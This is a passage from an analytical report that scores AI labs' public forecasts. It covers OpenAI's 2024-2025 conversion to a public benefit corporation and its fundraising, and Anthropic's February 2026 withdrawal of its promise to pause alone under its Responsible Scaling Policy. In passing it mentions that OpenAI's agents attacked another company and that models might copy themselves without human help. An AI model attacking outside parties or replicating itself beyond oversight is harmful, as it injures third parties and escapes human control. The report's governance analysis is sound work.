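| | Capped-profit company, 2019 | Board's plan, December 2024 | Public benefit corporation, October 2025 |
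|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the company | The nonprofit's board | The corporation's own board; the nonprofit is only a shareholder | The nonprofit appoints the directors and can halt a release on safety grounds |
| Who profits | Investors and employees up to the cap, then the nonprofit | All shareholders in proportion | All shareholders in proportion |
| What is capped | Each investor's return | Nothing | Nothing |
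| What comes first in a conflict | The mission | Directors balance the mission against other interests | The mission on safety and security; otherwise a balance |

When the 2025 restructuring closed, the OpenAI Foundation held 26 percent of the shares, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held 47 percent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation also holds a warrant, which gives it the right to receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

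### What the board claimed in 2024

The board wrote that investors wanted to back OpenAI but, at this scale, "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Conventional equity means ordinary shares with no limit on the return. "Bespokeness" is much vaguer. It could refer to the nonprofit's control of OpenAI or to the chain of companies through which it held that control: a for-profit arm that controlled a holding company, which controlled another for-profit. Hays (2024), in *OpenAI confirms plans to become a for-profit company*, reported that the nonprofit would lose its controlling role under the plan, so many readers would have taken the board to mean both.

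The sentence contains up to three forecasts:

- Investors will not provide very large sums while their returns are capped.
- They will not provide them while the nonprofit keeps control.
- Once OpenAI converts, the money will come.

A reader who thinks the board meant only the cap and the complicated corporate structure can drop the forecast about control. On that reading, though, the board's reason did not justify the most controversial part of its plan.

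### The funding record

| Date | Amount | Valuation | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2019 | $137 million in cash, plus computing credits | None | Donations |
| 2019 | Over $100 million | Not stated | First capped round, limit of 100 times |
| July 2019 | $1 billion | Not stated | Microsoft, in cash, with a capped return |
| 2019 to 2025 | Over $13 billion, including the 2019 billion | Not stated | Microsoft, reportedly for about 49 percent of profits |
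| October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | Reportedly conditional on a new structure without the cap |
| March 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion | Led by SoftBank; $22.5 billion conditional on the restructuring |
| October 2025 | None (conversion) | About $500 billion | Capped interests become ordinary shares |
| March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | $35 billion of it conditional on a stock market listing or a technical milestone |
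| November 2026 | $11 billion to $15 billion so far | $1.25 trillion | Part of a round meant to reach $30 billion |

The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026) lists the amounts and valuations from October 2024 to March 2026. The condition on the 2024 round comes from Reuters, in Business Recorder's *OpenAI outlines new for-profit structure to stay ahead in costly AI race*. The valuation at the conversion follows from the Foundation's 26 percent stake, which was worth about $130 billion.

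### Whether the cap kept investors away

Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI under a capped return, so the cap did not make large investments impossible, at least in the range OpenAI had expected to need. By the autumn of 2025, Microsoft's stake was worth around $135 billion, roughly ten times what it had paid.

The rounds of October 2024 and March 2025 also came before the conversion, but they are weaker evidence against the board's claim than Microsoft's investment. Altman had told his staff in September 2024 that OpenAI would become a more traditional company the next year, as Hays noted, and the investors in the October round reportedly insisted on the change. People who bought shares after that expected the cap on them to be removed.

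SoftBank's condition is the best evidence for the board's side. SoftBank approved the last $22.5 billion of its investment a few days before the conversion, on the understanding that OpenAI would complete it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). The condition applied to more than half of the $40 billion round, but not to the other $17.5 billion.

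Setting a condition doesn't prove that investors would have refused to invest without it, though. An investor who would have invested anyway still has reason to ask for better terms, and OpenAI's leaders, who wanted the conversion, had little reason to bargain hard against it. A published offer that an investor had turned down because of the cap would be clearer evidence.

A cap might deter investors even from a company they admire, for a good theoretical reason. Suppose a fund invests $1 billion and sees a 10 percent chance that its stake will grow fiftyfold, a 40 percent chance that it will double, and a 50 percent chance of losing everything.

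| Terms | Expected value of the $1 billion stake |
|---|---|
| No cap | $5.8 billion |
| Return capped at 10 times | $1.8 billion |
| Return capped at 10 times, with five times as many shares for the same money | $5.0 billion |
| Return capped at 100 times | $5.8 billion |

A company can normally make up for unattractive terms by lowering its share price, but that only partly works here. The cap depends on how much the fund invests, so extra shares add nothing once the fund reaches it. Even unlimited extra shares would not raise the expected value above $5.0 billion. A fund would buy ordinary shares in a rival with similar prospects if it could.

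But the cap's effect depends on the multiple, and a cap of 100 times makes no difference in this example. If the October 2024 investors had accepted that cap, they would have reached it only when OpenAI was worth about $15.7 trillion (ignoring later share sales). With a cap of 10 times, they would have reached it at $1.57 trillion, which is not far above OpenAI's valuation two years after that round. OpenAI has not published the multiples for its later rounds, so outsiders can't tell how much the cap cost investors.

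OpenAI could also have loosened the cap instead of removing it. The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would let the existing cap rise over time. The board's reason holds only if no milder change would have satisfied investors, and nothing in the public record shows that.

In May 2025 Altman gave a different reason for dropping the cap. He wrote that the structure had made sense when it looked as if there might be one dominant AGI project, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". He seems to mean that the cap existed to stop one company from keeping most of the wealth AGI creates, and that competition would now do this instead. This is hard to reconcile with the board's reason. If competition were sure to keep returns modest, few investors would ever reach the cap, so they would have little reason to object to it. Investors care about a cap only if they see a real chance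 of exceeding it, and in that case the nonprofit gave up something valuable by removing it.

### The nonprofit kept control and the money came anyway

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. It said it made this decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. In September, OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, wrote that the new arrangement, which kept the nonprofit in control, would "enable us to raise the capital required" (*Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, 2025). Nine months earlier, the board had given the need for capital as a reason for a plan that would have ended that control.

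SoftBank's behavior provides a rough test of whether control mattered to investors. It announced its investment in March 2025, when OpenAI still planned to end the nonprofit's control. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May, and SoftBank still approved the rest of the money in October. The next round was three times as large. If the forecast is read as including the end of nonprofit control, it did not come true.

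Objections from the attorneys general made this test possible. Without them, OpenAI would probably have ended the nonprofit's control, raised the $122 billion and cited the money as proof that it had been right, and critics would have had no way to show otherwise.

The board's defenders can reply that the nonprofit has less control than it had before, so perhaps investors got enough of what they wanted. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the original plan, compares the two arrangements in detail. The nonprofit used to manage the business, but now it appoints the corporation's directors and has a committee that can stop the release of a model. Other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

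OpenAI removed the profit cap at the same time as it weakened the nonprofit's control, so nobody can separate the effects of the two changes. The evidence shows that investors were willing to invest while a nonprofit appointed the board, but it doesn't rule out that they would have refused under the full 2019 arrangement.

Altman seems to believe the original nonprofit structure was a burden. In February 2026 he said one of his regrets was keeping it for as long as OpenAI did, according to Tech Newsday.

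### Did conversion bring the money in?

OpenAI (2026) announced the $122 billion round on March 31, five months after the conversion. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and SoftBank and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion each. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that $35 billion of Amazon's share depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. Even without that $35 billion, the round was more than twice the size of any before it.

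The board had written that a public benefit corporation "will enable us to raise the necessary capital". A fair test is whether OpenAI raised its largest round to date within a year of the conversion. It did, so if "will" means a probability of at least 0.9, the Brier score is 0.01 or lower. The forecast was not hard to make, because OpenAI's previous round had been about six times as large as the one before it. Someone who relied only on that trend and gave a probability of 0.8 would have scored 0.04.

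Other things had also changed besides the conversion. OpenAI was earning $2 billion a month by March 2026, and investors were putting very large sums into other AI companies that had not gone through a conversion. Investors would presumably have put some of the $122 billion into OpenAI even if it had kept its profit cap.

OpenAI's fundraising went less well in the autumn of 2026. It set out to raise $30 billion and, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026), initially sought a valuation of $1.5 trillion. By November 6 it had $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) relays a CNBC report that the total reached $15 billion a few days later. Investors had become cooler toward AI companies in general, and although ordinary shares let OpenAI sell to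 more people, they didn't guarantee demand.

Whether OpenAI has raised "the necessary capital" depends on how much it decides to spend. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a July report that OpenAI had committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centers. The two rounds since the conversion come to at most $137 billion, about a fifth of that. Revenue will have to pay for much of the rest. A company that can increase its own need for money this way can always truthfully say that its current structure doesn't bring in enough.

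The new form also makes it easier to sell shares to the public, but OpenAI has put that off until 2027. Altman said in September 2026 that the company was adjusting to more capable AI and wanted to make some decisions "without the pressure of being a newly public company". The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026) reports that he wanted to get through a period of heightened safety concerns first. This reason is sensible, and it partly supports the critics of the conversion, who had argued that shareholders' interests could interfere with safety decisions.

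### Labs with other structures

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start, and it has raised money on the same scale as OpenAI. It raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, and held its initial public offering (IPO) in November. Anthropic (2026) reports gross proceeds of about $93.5 billion from the IPO and another $26 billion from a private sale to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) notes that the previous IPO record was the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June.

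Anthropic's success in raising capital supports the board's claim that investors will pay for ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation. It also counts against the idea that investors insist on controlling the company. In 2023 Anthropic said that a trust whose members hold no shares in the company would gain the power to choose most of Anthropic's board, and investors kept buying shares.

None of this shows how much a capped company could have raised, because no other leading lab has capped investors' returns. Meta isn't a useful comparison either, since it can pay for AI out of its advertising profits. A better comparison would be a lab with strong products and a published cap that asked investors for $50 billion.

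In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI wrote that no existing legal structure it knew of struck "the right balance", although Delaware had allowed public benefit corporations since 2013. By 2025 Altman was calling them the standard form for AGI labs. OpenAI had not said in 2019 that a public benefit corporation would fail to raise money. It had wanted the mission to come first, which that form does not require. In 2025 it gave up part of that priority for capital, which it had not been willing to do in 2019.

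### Objections and replies

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit against the company. They argued that the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission, and that OpenAI had used its unusual structure to recruit people who might otherwise have gone elsewhere. OpenAI replied that the nonprofit would remain and the mission would stay the same. A month later, it dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control.

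These critics disagreed with OpenAI about what the money is for, and mostly did not deny that frontier AI is expensive. Altman wrote that making AI "broadly available to all of humanity" requires hundreds of billions of dollars, which may well be right if OpenAI is to build and serve the best models itself. But its stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, and its charter foresees a case in which it should stop competing and help another lab. Not For Private Gain makes this point, and criticizes the shift of OpenAI's commercial goals "from means to end". If OpenAI could serve its mission with a smaller company, it needed the capital more for its ambitions than for its mission, but funding figures can't show whether it could.

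The coalition still called the outcome a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan. The attorneys general had obtained 20 concessions, including a requirement that directors consider only the mission in safety and security decisions. The coalition's main remaining worry was that the two boards have almost the same members, so a director who is supposed to restrain the corporation on the Foundation's behalf is usually also a director of the corporation. The coalition also noted that the warrant pays the Foundation for very rapid growth, which could bias its safety committee toward speed.

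OpenAI answers that the Foundation can do more good with a large block of shares than with a claim on distant profits. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, October 2025) called the Foundation one of the best resourced philanthropic organizations ever and announced a $25 billion commitment to health and AI resilience. It also said that OpenAI was better for the changes the attorneys general had sought.

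Whether the Foundation got a fair price is a separate dispute. Mowshowitz argued that it should have received more than half the shares because it was giving up the profits above the cap, which could reach trillions if AGI goes well. OpenAI replied by pointing to the warrant, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Neither side can prove its case while the old caps and the exact terms of the warrant remain secret.

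Musk claimed in his lawsuit that OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose by turning into a business, but the case produced no findings on the need for capital. Fortune (2026) reported that on May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury in Oakland took two hours to decide that he had sued too late. Daniel Schrager explains in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, that OpenAI argued Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and the for-profit company dated from 2019, both well outside the three-year limit.

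The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding. When the verdict came in, an expert for Musk was attributing $134 billion of OpenAI's value to his donations, which totaled less than $46 million in cash. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, although the judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, according to Fortune. The jurors never considered whether OpenAI had to restructure, so the verdict doesn't prove that it did.

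### Scorecard

| Implied forecast | Resolution criterion | Verdict | Timing | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019: donations will not reach the billions OpenAI needs | Comparison with an OpenAI that kept relying on donations | Cannot be scored | Very likely right, given $137 million in cash by 2019 | None |
| 2019: a capped-profit company can raise about $10 billion | At least $10 billion invested before the next change of structure | Came true | Microsoft alone had passed this by autumn 2025 | None, since OpenAI published the figure only in 2024 |
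| 2019: about $10 billion will be enough to build AGI | OpenAI does not need much more | Did not come true | The board said so in December 2024 | None, for the same reason |
| 2019: OpenAI can wait until after AGI to work out how to make money | No commercial product before AGI | Did not come true | First product in 2020 | None, since OpenAI only hoped for this |
| 2024: investors will not provide very large sums under a cap | A large offer of capped shares with no promise to convert | Cannot be scored | Investors' conditions in 2024 and 2025 support it | None |
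| 2024: they will not provide them while the nonprofit keeps control (if "bespokeness" includes control) | A round above $40 billion while the nonprofit appoints the board | Did not come true | March 2026 | None, since the board did not say this outright |
| 2024: conversion will bring the money in | A record round within a year of conversion | Came true | March 2026, five months later | 0.01 or better |

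## Anthropic's claim that pausing alone would not help

Anthropic raised money on the same scale as OpenAI without changing its legal form, but it gave up its best-known safety commitment. In 2023 it promised to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it withdrew that promise, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one careful company stopped while the others carried on.

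### What Anthropic promised and what it withdrew

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023. The company sorted AI models into safety levels loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for work with dangerous germs. It put its best model, Claude 2, at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon, or would show early signs of being able to copy itself without human help.

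Anthropic planned to test for these abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power. If a model came close to the next level before the matching safeguards were ready, the company would stop training it until they were. The tests were meant to trigger early, with a sixfold margin, so that a model could not pass the threshold for the next level between two tests.

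In a footnote, Anthropic said that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It made one exception, for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, said the company was adopting its own policy "unilaterally" and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

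| Version | If safeguards are not ready | If rivals are less careful |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Anthropic pauses training or restricts release | Anthropic might lower its own safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic commits to delay only if it is clearly ahead, or if all close rivals have strong safeguards | Anthropic follows a less demanding plan of its own |
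| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.0, but Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases | As in 3.0 |

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was still strict about Anthropic's own conduct. As a last resort, the company would delete a model's weights if it could not secure them. But the policy also widened an exception based on what rivals did. If another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

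Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic kept the level 3 protections it already had, but split everything beyond them into a plan it would follow whatever its rivals did and a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could weaken if rivals did not keep up, but now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

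### The published reasons

Anthropic's main reason, given in the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that the danger to society depends on all the leading developers together. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

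In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that it was often unclear whether a model had passed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet the highest security requirements alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that one executive told *TIME* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". It also reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

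Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, gave a somewhat different account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), writing that the change was mainly about fixing design flaws. Most people understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed hackers once models reached certain abilities, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach them within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in time without pausing, potentially for years, or doing something about as disruptive. He also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models fell short of the thresholds, because admitting otherwise could badly damage the company, but he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls.

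The record fits his description of the pressure. On February 10, two weeks before the revision, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its public log that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating entry-level research. It added that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. The thresholds were starting to matter when Anthropic removed the consequences of crossing them, although Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for a year.

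These reasons imply three forecasts:

- Less careful labs would overtake a lab that stopped alone, and this would leave the world less safe.
- Other leading labs would not stop on their own either.
- Anthropic would carry out the measures it offered in place of the old promise.

Behind the 2023 policy was an earlier forecast, that other labs and governments would follow Anthropic's example.

### Whether others followed

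Anthropic itself assessed the 2023 forecast, in more detail than any other lab has assessed a forecast covered so far in this report. It had hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards. Anthropic counted this as a success because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with such frameworks. California, New York and the European Union then began to require large developers to write and publish them.

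But a company can publish a framework without promising to stop. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had put a similar clause in its own policy six months earlier. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI copied Anthropic, but if Anthropic's example led other companies to adopt safety frameworks, it may have led them to adopt the exceptions too.

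Governments also copied the easier of the companies' practices. Karnofsky wrote that no regulation had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under certain conditions. He thought politicians were much more willing to require what companies already did than what no company had tried.

Anthropic planned to install safeguards when a model crossed a danger threshold, and it also hoped to use the evidence to persuade other labs and governments to act. It activated its level 3 protections in May 2025, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. But the evidence was too weak to persuade many people. Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that it was high. The company also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still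 ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end.

Anthropic concluded that this hope "did not play out in practice", though there was some effect. It seems fairer to say that the hope partly came true, because some other companies installed similar filters.

The threshold for automated AI research has been just as hard to define and measure. In February, Anthropic set it at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. It revised the definition in April and again in July, when it wrote in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". METR's October estimate of how much Anthropic had sped up was too imprecise to show whether the company had reached the threshold, and METR's baseline may differ from Anthropic's. Under the old policy, whether the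 company had to stop could have depended on a judgement this uncertain.

### The measures that replaced the promise

Anthropic offered two new kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out public but non-binding safety goals. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, describes the dangers of Anthropic's models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the dangers.

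The first Roadmap and the first Risk Report came out with the policy in February. On April 2 Anthropic reported that it had met two of the Roadmap's goals, which were to launch ambitious research projects on information security and to complete an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. These were easy goals, since launching a project takes much less work than finishing one. Anthropic had not missed a Risk Report deadline by July 8, when version 3.4 took effect, because the second report was not due until late August.

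The forecast came true up to that point, but Anthropic had already begun to change the terms. In February it promised to share complete Risk Reports with all staff who had regular security clearance. In July it changed this to at least 200 employees, with a lightly redacted version for the rest, because the company was growing and some of the material was very sensitive. Other changes made the terms stricter. In April Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose most of the company's board, request an outside review of any Risk Report and approve the reviewers. In July it also committed to disclosing when it had removed something from the public version.

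Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. In February it had committed to outside review only if a report was heavily redacted and covered a model past the automated-research threshold. Outside review has limits too, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment showed.

### What would happen to a lab that stopped

Whether rivals would overtake a lab that paused depends mostly on the length of the pause. In 2026, open-weight models were only a few months behind the best closed ones. If a leading lab stopped for a year while everyone else kept up their pace, a better model would probably be free to download within six months. The lab's closest commercial rivals would pass it sooner. Karnofsky thought meeting the old security requirements might take a pause of several years, and for a pause that long, the prediction that rivals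 would overtake the lab is almost certainly right.

A leading lab can, however, stop some of its work briefly without an obvious lasting loss. After its partial two-week pause following the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI still released Astra by the autumn and remained one of the leading labs. But the pause doesn't seem to have led its rivals to slow down, and METR's October estimate suggests that Anthropic, for one, was speeding up.

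OpenAI's two-week pause also bears on the most precise forecast anyone at Anthropic made. Karnofsky, speaking for himself, did not believe any frontier company would pause or slow down "by a significant amount" on its own because of a policy like this. Two weeks is probably not significant compared with the years he had in mind, so his forecast holds so far. If he meant a probability of 0.6 to 0.9, he scores 0.16 to 0.01. Anyone who noticed that no leading lab had ever done this could have scored just as well. A reader who thinks the pause was significant and that OpenAI's safety framework caused it would give him 0.36 to 0.81.

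Even if less careful labs overtook Anthropic, the world would not necessarily be less safe. When several labs are close together, a pause by one barely changes the overall pace, so both the harm and the benefit of pausing may be small. Anthropic's argument then depends on what the careful lab would lose by pausing.

Anthropic expects it would lose its ability to do safety research if it paused alone. It could still study its existing models, though, and in 2023 it planned to keep selling access to them during a pause. It raised about $120 billion in November 2026, which would pay for a lot of research. But its new shareholders presumably expect growth, and researchers disagree about how much they can learn from older models.

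Informed people disagree about whether Anthropic would also lose influence by pausing alone. Williams and Freund think that a pause would have credibly signaled danger and could have pushed others to act. Karnofsky expected that in the politics of early 2026 it would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He compared the race to a game in which an offer of a draw is most credible when it comes from the player who is ahead. But he thought that pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances, and opposed only promising it in advance.

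Anthropic's claim that pausing alone would leave the world less safe cannot be scored. A leading lab would provide better evidence if it paused for six months and published its reasons, and outsiders could then see whether rivals slowed down, governments acted and the lab kept its researchers.

### Was the reason already available in 2023?

Critics objected more to how Anthropic had presented the old policy than to the new one. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) argued that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on, though he thanked it for saying so in advance. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a longtime critic of the company, who thought the old policy "obviously unworkable" and agreed that Anthropic should drop it. Habryka said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When someone complained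 that the conditions for a pause were unclear, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that they were "very clear" and that the critic had evidently not read the policy.

The critics are right that the reason was available in 2023. METR, which helped develop the idea of these policies, warned in its introductory post that year that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead. It suggested an escape clause that would let a company continue if its rivals' work was dangerous enough and it had tried everything else, as long as it said openly that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy had a much narrower exception than METR had proposed, and in a footnote Anthropic rejected the argument it would use in 2026.

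Anthropic's defenders reply that competition and politics had changed. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher whom thezvi quotes, said "We misjudged what the environment would look like at this point". This defense has some merit, because in 2023 the company could reasonably hope that governments would soon require every lab to do what it was doing, but by 2026 the US government was putting competitiveness first.

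But the dates don't fit the political explanation very well. Anthropic widened its exception for rivals on October 15, 2024, three weeks before the presidential election that did the most to change American policy. Karnofsky began pushing for the full revision in February 2025, and wrote a year later that the poor prospects for regulation were "not a very recent update". The political change explains why Anthropic gave up hope that others would stop too, but not why it had promised to stop regardless.

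A better defense is that the first company to propose restraint has to commit before it knows whether others will follow, and can reasonably withdraw if nobody does. By that reasoning, Anthropic should have announced the 2023 policy as an offer, for instance by promising to keep it for two years and then drop it unless OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made the same promise. Rivals would have had a clearer reason to respond, and employees and supporters would have known what they were relying on.

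Critics also say that the same reason would excuse almost anything, and thezvi expects it to become a "basically universal excuse" for going ahead however great the risk. Anthropic did say it would still delay a highly capable model if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. It would also delay if it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, could show that it had contained the risk. With several labs a few months apart, the first condition will rarely hold, and a single careless competitor is enough to rule out the second. So the reason would not excuse everything, but it would probably apply in most situations Anthropic is likely to face.

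The prediction that other labs would continue can also be self-fulfilling. If each lab refuses to stop because it expects the others to continue, all of them continue and every lab's prediction comes true. That would not show that restraint was impossible. Karnofsky rejects this picture because he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat anyone's pause as an opportunity. In that case, promises between labs would fail even if most of them wanted to stop.

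### The proposal for joint limits

An exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 offers some evidence on whether the leading labs want to stop. The Next Web reported that on November 30 Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested using perplexity, or how well a model predicts text, as the measure.

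Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He said a limit based on perplexity would also push labs toward reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without making it much better at predicting text. Limiting computing power instead would leave a large gap, he said, because most recent progress has come from better algorithms.

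Neither company rejected joint limits in principle. They disagreed about how to measure capability, which is hard but something researchers can work on. Joint restraint therefore seems more likely than it did in the spring, when Bowman endorsed a post saying that voluntary slowdowns could no longer plausibly lead to an agreement between the labs. Anthropic had also allowed for joint restraint in its 2026 policy, which commits it to match rivals if they can all show that they have contained the risk.

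This was only a proposal, and no limits were in force in early December. Limits would work only if Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs also accepted them or were unable to catch up. OpenAI made its offer four months after its agents attacked another company and two weeks after California sued it, so it had reasons to look responsible. The offer is weak evidence about a lone pause, because OpenAI was asking others to accept limits too. But it does suggest that Anthropic had more choices than stopping alone or carrying on. For example, Anthropic could have kept its old promise for a fixed period while publicly asking OpenAI and Google DeepMind to match it.

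### Scorecard

| Implied forecast | Resolution criterion | Verdict | Timing | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023: other labs will adopt similar policies | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others publish them by February 2026 | Came true | The first within months | None, since Anthropic only hoped for this |
| Anthropic, 2023: crossing a threshold will persuade other labs and governments to act | Matching safeguards elsewhere by February 2026 | Partly came true | Some labs added similar filters; no government required them | None, for the same reason |
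| Anthropic, 2026: if one lab stops alone, less careful labs will overtake it and the world will be less safe | A leading lab stops for months and outsiders study the effects | Cannot be scored | OpenAI's partial pause in August 2026 was too short | None |
| Karnofsky, 2026: no frontier lab will slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy | No leading lab stops for several months by December 1, 2026 | Came true | Held so far; no end date | 0.16 to 0.01 |
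| Anthropic, 2026: it will publish Risk Reports and a Roadmap and report its progress | No missed deadline by July 8, 2026 | Came true | First documents in February, first progress update in April | None, since Anthropic decides |

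## What the scores say about sincerity

Anthropic's critics and defenders mostly agree about what its policy said and when it changed, but they disagree about whether the company believed the reasons it gave. People have had much the same argument about OpenAI and Meta. The table compares a leading forecast from each of the six cases, with extra rows for Meta and for Anthropic's 2023 policy.

| Case | Forecast | Verdict | Timing | Did the error favor the lab? | Did the lab acknowledge it? |
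|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI, 2019: people will misuse the full model at scale | Did not come true | Harms came later, mostly with better models | Unclear: the warning brought publicity but cost goodwill | Yes, within nine months |
| Open weights | OpenAI, 2023: everyone will see that open-sourcing AI is unwise | Did not come true | Still not true in December 2026 | Yes, it supported secrecy about a valuable product | Partly: Altman said OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history |
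| Open weights | Meta, 2024: Llama will become the most advanced in the industry | Did not come true | Missed in 2025 | Yes, it gave developers a reason to choose Llama | Only tacitly |
| Building AI sooner | OpenAI, 2023: building AGI earlier will make takeoff slower | Cannot be scored | No date given | No error established, but the claim suited OpenAI | Altman later thought a fast takeoff more likely, without withdrawing the argument |
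| Early release | OpenAI, 2023: society will adapt while the stakes are low | Partly came true | Low stakes lasted until about July 2026 | Yes, it supported releasing products | Partly, by calling for paid-for "resilience" and a way to slow down |
| Restructuring | OpenAI, 2024: investors will not provide very large sums under nonprofit control | Did not come true, if the board meant control | March 2026 | Yes, OpenAI's leaders wanted to convert | No, it gave the same reason for keeping control |
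| Pausing | Anthropic, 2023: crossing a danger threshold will persuade others to act | Partly came true | By February 2026 | Unclear: the policy won trust but also bound the company | Yes, in detail |
| Pausing | Anthropic, 2026: stopping alone will leave the world less safe | Cannot be scored | Nobody has tried a long pause | No error established, but the claim suited Anthropic | Does not apply |

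### What the cases share

The six scorecards contain 35 forecasts in total. Nine came true, seven partly came true, eight did not come true, and eleven cannot be scored. Nine of those eleven depend on a comparison with an untried alternative, such as a world in which labs kept their models private. Of the other two, Sutskever's warning about open models had no date, and it is too early to judge Altman's forecast of a slow takeoff.

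A lab can be sincere when it justifies a choice with a claim about an untried alternative. Anyone who defends a choice has to argue that the alternative would have been worse, so the most important part of a justification is usually the part that nobody can observe. But a lab can also choose which alternative to compare itself with. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". People who favor a pause often have a milder version in mind. Irving's *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) describes one in which a lab stops its most advanced training, moves the staff to safety research and products, and starts again if nobody else stops. Irving was answering another writer, not Anthropic, and admitted that companies are bad at acting on the ambiguous evidence this plan would produce. Lifland's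 *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) proposes a pause as soon as possible to show China that America is serious, followed by negotiations, with development resuming slowly if they fail. Anthropic's argument against stopping while everyone else carries on is much weaker against a pause that ends if nobody else joins it.

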